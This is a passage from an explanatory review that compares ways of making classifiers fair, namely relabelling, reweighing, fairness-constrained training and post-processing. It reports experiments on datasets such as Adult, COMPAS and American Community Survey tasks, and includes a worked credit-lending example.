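All three methods came close to the targets. Cost-sensitive training varied the most between runs when the target was zero, with a standard deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.005 for resampling and 0.004 for group thresholds. It also missed by more on the COMPAS data, where its average gap was 0.087 for a target of 0.06, compared with 0.056 for resampling. One possible reason is that the experiments adjusted $t$ while the network was still training, so the best value could change after the search had narrowed. But resampling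 used the same schedule and did better, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Zeng and colleagues also tested their methods against six earlier ones, two from each stage, and report that theirs compare favourably. The six did not include the FairScoreTransformer.

### Soft labels against adjusted predictions

The FairScoreTransformer allows a more direct test of what is lost by relabelling, because a bank can use its formula in two ways. The bank can put each new applicant's score through the formula, which is post-processing, or train a second model with the transformed scores as soft labels. Both versions aim for the same scores, so any difference between their results comes from the second model.

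Wei and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Features after coding | Positive outcomes | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 45,222 | 98 | 24.8% | Sex or race |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | 401 | 54.5% | Sex or race |
| German credit | 1,000 | 58 | 70.0% | Age |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) | 15,830 | 138 | 17.2% | Race |

Wei and colleagues split each dataset ten times into 75% training and 25% test data, and used logistic regression and boosted trees as the learners. The ten rival methods were massaging, reweighing, the 2017 method that changes features and labels together, three post-processing methods, and four in-processing methods, including reductions. They also tried a third version of their method, which fits the multipliers on the test applicants as a batch. This is possible because fitting them requires scores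 and group memberships but no outcomes.

The two post-processing versions produced scores at least as good as every rival's, measured by Brier score or by how well the scores ranked people, with a few slight exceptions for boosted trees. Their main advantage was that they could achieve smaller gaps in average scores. The soft-label version sometimes did worse, particularly with boosted trees on the Adult and MEPS data.

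For yes-or-no decisions, the post-processing versions were usually close to the best method, even though they constrain average scores rather than the decisions themselves. On the Adult data, however, some other methods reached smaller gaps in decisions. The soft-label version was again worse with boosted trees on Adult, but with logistic regression it was among the best methods on COMPAS. The German dataset was too small to give clear results.

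Wei and colleagues think the losses probably come from the second model, which only approximates the transformed scores that post-processing calculates exactly.

This explains why soft labels can do worse, but not why the problem was greater with boosted trees. One reason may be that boosted trees do not tend to preserve each group's average soft label, whereas logistic regression does when group membership is a feature. Wei and colleagues also chose each learner's settings by cross-validation once per training set and used the same settings for every method, so they may not have suited the soft labels.

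The soft labels worked worst with linear support vector machines, where Wei and colleagues call the results unacceptable. They suggest that the weights may not suit a learner that does not estimate probabilities. A short calculation supports this. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which for a score $f$ is $\max(0,1-f)$ on a positive row and $\max(0,1+f)$ on a negative one. For a person with soft label $p$ and a score between −1 and 1, the weighted pair of rows has a loss of

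$$p(1-f)+(1-p)(1+f)=1+(1-2p)f$$

This is lowest at $f=1$ whenever $p$ is above 1/2, so soft labels of 0.55 and 0.95 have the same target and the exact probability is lost. The post-processed version, which adjusted probabilities estimated from a support vector machine's output, clearly beat a fair in-processing method designed for such machines.

In a test on the Adult data with four groups, defined by both sex and race, soft labels led to a much smaller gap in decisions than post-processing did when used with logistic regression and a parity constraint. This may be luck, since neither version targets decisions directly. With boosted trees, the soft-label version again had worse accuracy and Brier scores.

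The reductions method was the strongest competitor and could handle every setting that the FairScoreTransformer could, but it trained nearly 30 models on average, compared with one for post-processing and two for soft labels. The older pre-processing methods did less well. Other methods often beat massaging on both fairness and performance. Reweighing offered a good trade-off but left a substantial fairness gap, and neither method lets the user choose the size of that gap.

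Some of the ten competing methods were hard to run. The 2017 method could not handle more than about five features. One in-processing method for equalized odds failed to find a solution on nine of ten COMPAS training sets, and a version of another that used a nonlinear support vector machine had not finished on the Adult data after 24 hours. Wei and colleagues ran separate comparisons with simpler versions or fewer features, so the main results do not cover all ten methods equally.

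### Post-processing against a thousand models

Wei and colleagues found that Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method for equalized odds was less competitive than other methods. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that such comparisons are often unfair to this method. Researchers usually require it to make error rates exactly equal, while other methods allow a small gap and keep more accuracy. The other methods may also start from a better underlying model.

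They solve the first problem with a version of post-processing that allows a chosen gap $r$. A bank can vary a group's false and true positive rates by changing its threshold, and can reach the rates in between by randomising between thresholds. A linear program picks the pair of rates for each group that minimises total error, with neither rate differing by more than $r$ between groups. Exact equality can force the bank to randomise decisions in every group but one. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 0.05 removes the need to randomise.

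For the second problem, they introduce *unprocessing*, which takes a model, including one trained to be fair, and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy with no fairness constraint. Suppose a fair model has 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.05, and an ordinary model has 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.30. Neither is better on both accuracy and gap. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 79%, the ordinary model has the better scores. It should then match or beat 78% accuracy after post-processing reduces its gap to 0.05.

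Cruz and Hardt tested this idea on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, including income, employment and health insurance. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the goal was equalized odds across four racial groups. They combined four ordinary learners with five fairness methods, which gave 20 combinations including the learners on their own. For each combination they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 per task. Including a second experiment on two racial groups and another on medical data, they trained 11,000 models in total.

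For each dataset, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness. They then post-processed this one model to meet each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data. At every level of fairness, the post-processed model matched or beat the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

Ordinary training doesn't always give the best scores. The chosen model always used boosted trees, but on three of the five main tasks it came from a fairness method. For travel time and employment, this was a pre-processing method that removes correlations between the features and the group. For changes of address, it was the grid-search version of reductions. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may produce better models because they use much more computation. Reductions took roughly 10 to 100 times as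 long to train as ordinary boosted trees, whereas the linear program usually took a few seconds.

The study's two pre-processing methods both change the features, and on their own they gave poor trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The study did not test massaging, reweighing or soft labels, so we can learn little from its results about how well relabelling works.

In theory, soft labels should give a similar result if the constraint is mean score parity and the model can use group membership, because the transformation keeps people in the same order within each group. Any decisions made by applying group thresholds to perfect soft labels can therefore also be made by applying group thresholds to the original scores. Soft labels can't improve on good post-processing in this case, and a second model adds its own errors. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found for boosted trees.

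Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, for which boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities, and not images or text. The results on the medical data, which had only 23,380 training rows, went in the same direction as the others but had wide confidence intervals. In the experiments with two racial groups, some tasks were weak tests because the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four tasks and below 0.01 on two.

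### When changing the data works better

Theory supports Cruz and Hardt's result under one main condition, that an ordinary model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing such scores gives nearly the best possible classifier with equalized odds. Post-processing can fail badly if the scores are poor, and Woodworth and colleagues (2017) constructed examples of this in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*.

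A simple example shows how reweighing can then do better. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size, and 80% of people in group 1 repay, compared with 20% in group 0. The bank also has a yes-or-no credit check that is correct 75% of the time for both repayers and defaulters in each group. The bank wants equalized odds and uses a decision tree with a single split.

Without changes to the data, the tree splits on the group because that gives 80% accuracy, while the credit check would give only 75%. Everyone in group 1 then gets a score of 0.8 and everyone in group 0 gets 0.2. A post-processor that uses only the score and the group can't distinguish repayers from defaulters within a group, so it must approve both at the same rate. Equalized odds requires that rate to be the same in both groups. Half of all applicants repay, so accuracy is 50% whatever the rate.

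Reweighing makes the outcome independent of the group. In group 1, repayers get a weight of $0.25/0.4=0.625$ and defaulters get $0.25/0.1=2.5$. In group 0 the weights are swapped. On the weighted data, splitting on the group gives 50% accuracy and splitting on the credit check still gives 75%, so the tree splits on the credit check. It approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Its accuracy on the original data is 75%.

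| | Accuracy | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-split tree | 80% | No |
| The same tree after post-processing | 50% | Yes |
| One-split tree trained on reweighed data | 75% | Yes |

Reweighing does better than post-processing because it changes which feature the model uses, and post-processing cannot recover information that the model did not use. This advantage depends on the model being too simple to use both features. A tree with more splits would give scores of 0.92 and 0.57 in group 1, and 0.43 and 0.08 in group 0. Post-processing would then also reach 75%, with a threshold of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. The advantage also depends on the credit check being equally informative in both groups, because otherwise reweighing would not generally produce equalized odds.

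Changing the data can also be more practical when the bank cannot use new applicants' group membership, for example for legal reasons. A post-processor needs a second model to estimate every new applicant's group. With soft labels, only the data owner needs such a model, and only to prepare the data.

Wei and colleagues repeated some of their experiments without group membership as a feature. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, the soft-label version no longer did worse than post-processing and may have ranked people slightly better. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, it still did worse with boosted trees.

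### What each approach needs

A bank that has good scores and is allowed to use group membership can usually start with post-processing, which takes little compute and is easy to adjust. The other approaches become more useful when the scores are poor, when the bank is not allowed to use group membership, or when it wants to share data with others who will train their own models.

| | Changing labels or weights | Changing the training algorithm | Changing the predictions |
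|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The data owner needs no access to the modeller's model, but may have to train models of their own | Full control of training | Access to the model's scores, or at least its decisions |
| Group membership at prediction time | Needed only if the owner prepared the data for a model that uses it | Depends on the method; reductions can work without it | Usually needed; some methods can use an estimate based on other features |
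| Retraining | The modeller trains on the new data; the FairScoreTransformer needs two models in total | Often repeated; reductions needed nearly 30 models on average | None |
| Control over the disparity level | Direct for the data, indirect for the modeller's model; massaging and reweighing have no setting for it in their basic form | Direct in many methods, but changing the level usually means training again | Direct in methods with adjustable thresholds, and easy to change later |
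| Guarantee for unknown modellers | Only under conditions, such as a close fit to the soft labels | None, unless they agree to use the same algorithm | None, unless someone adjusts each modeller's predictions |
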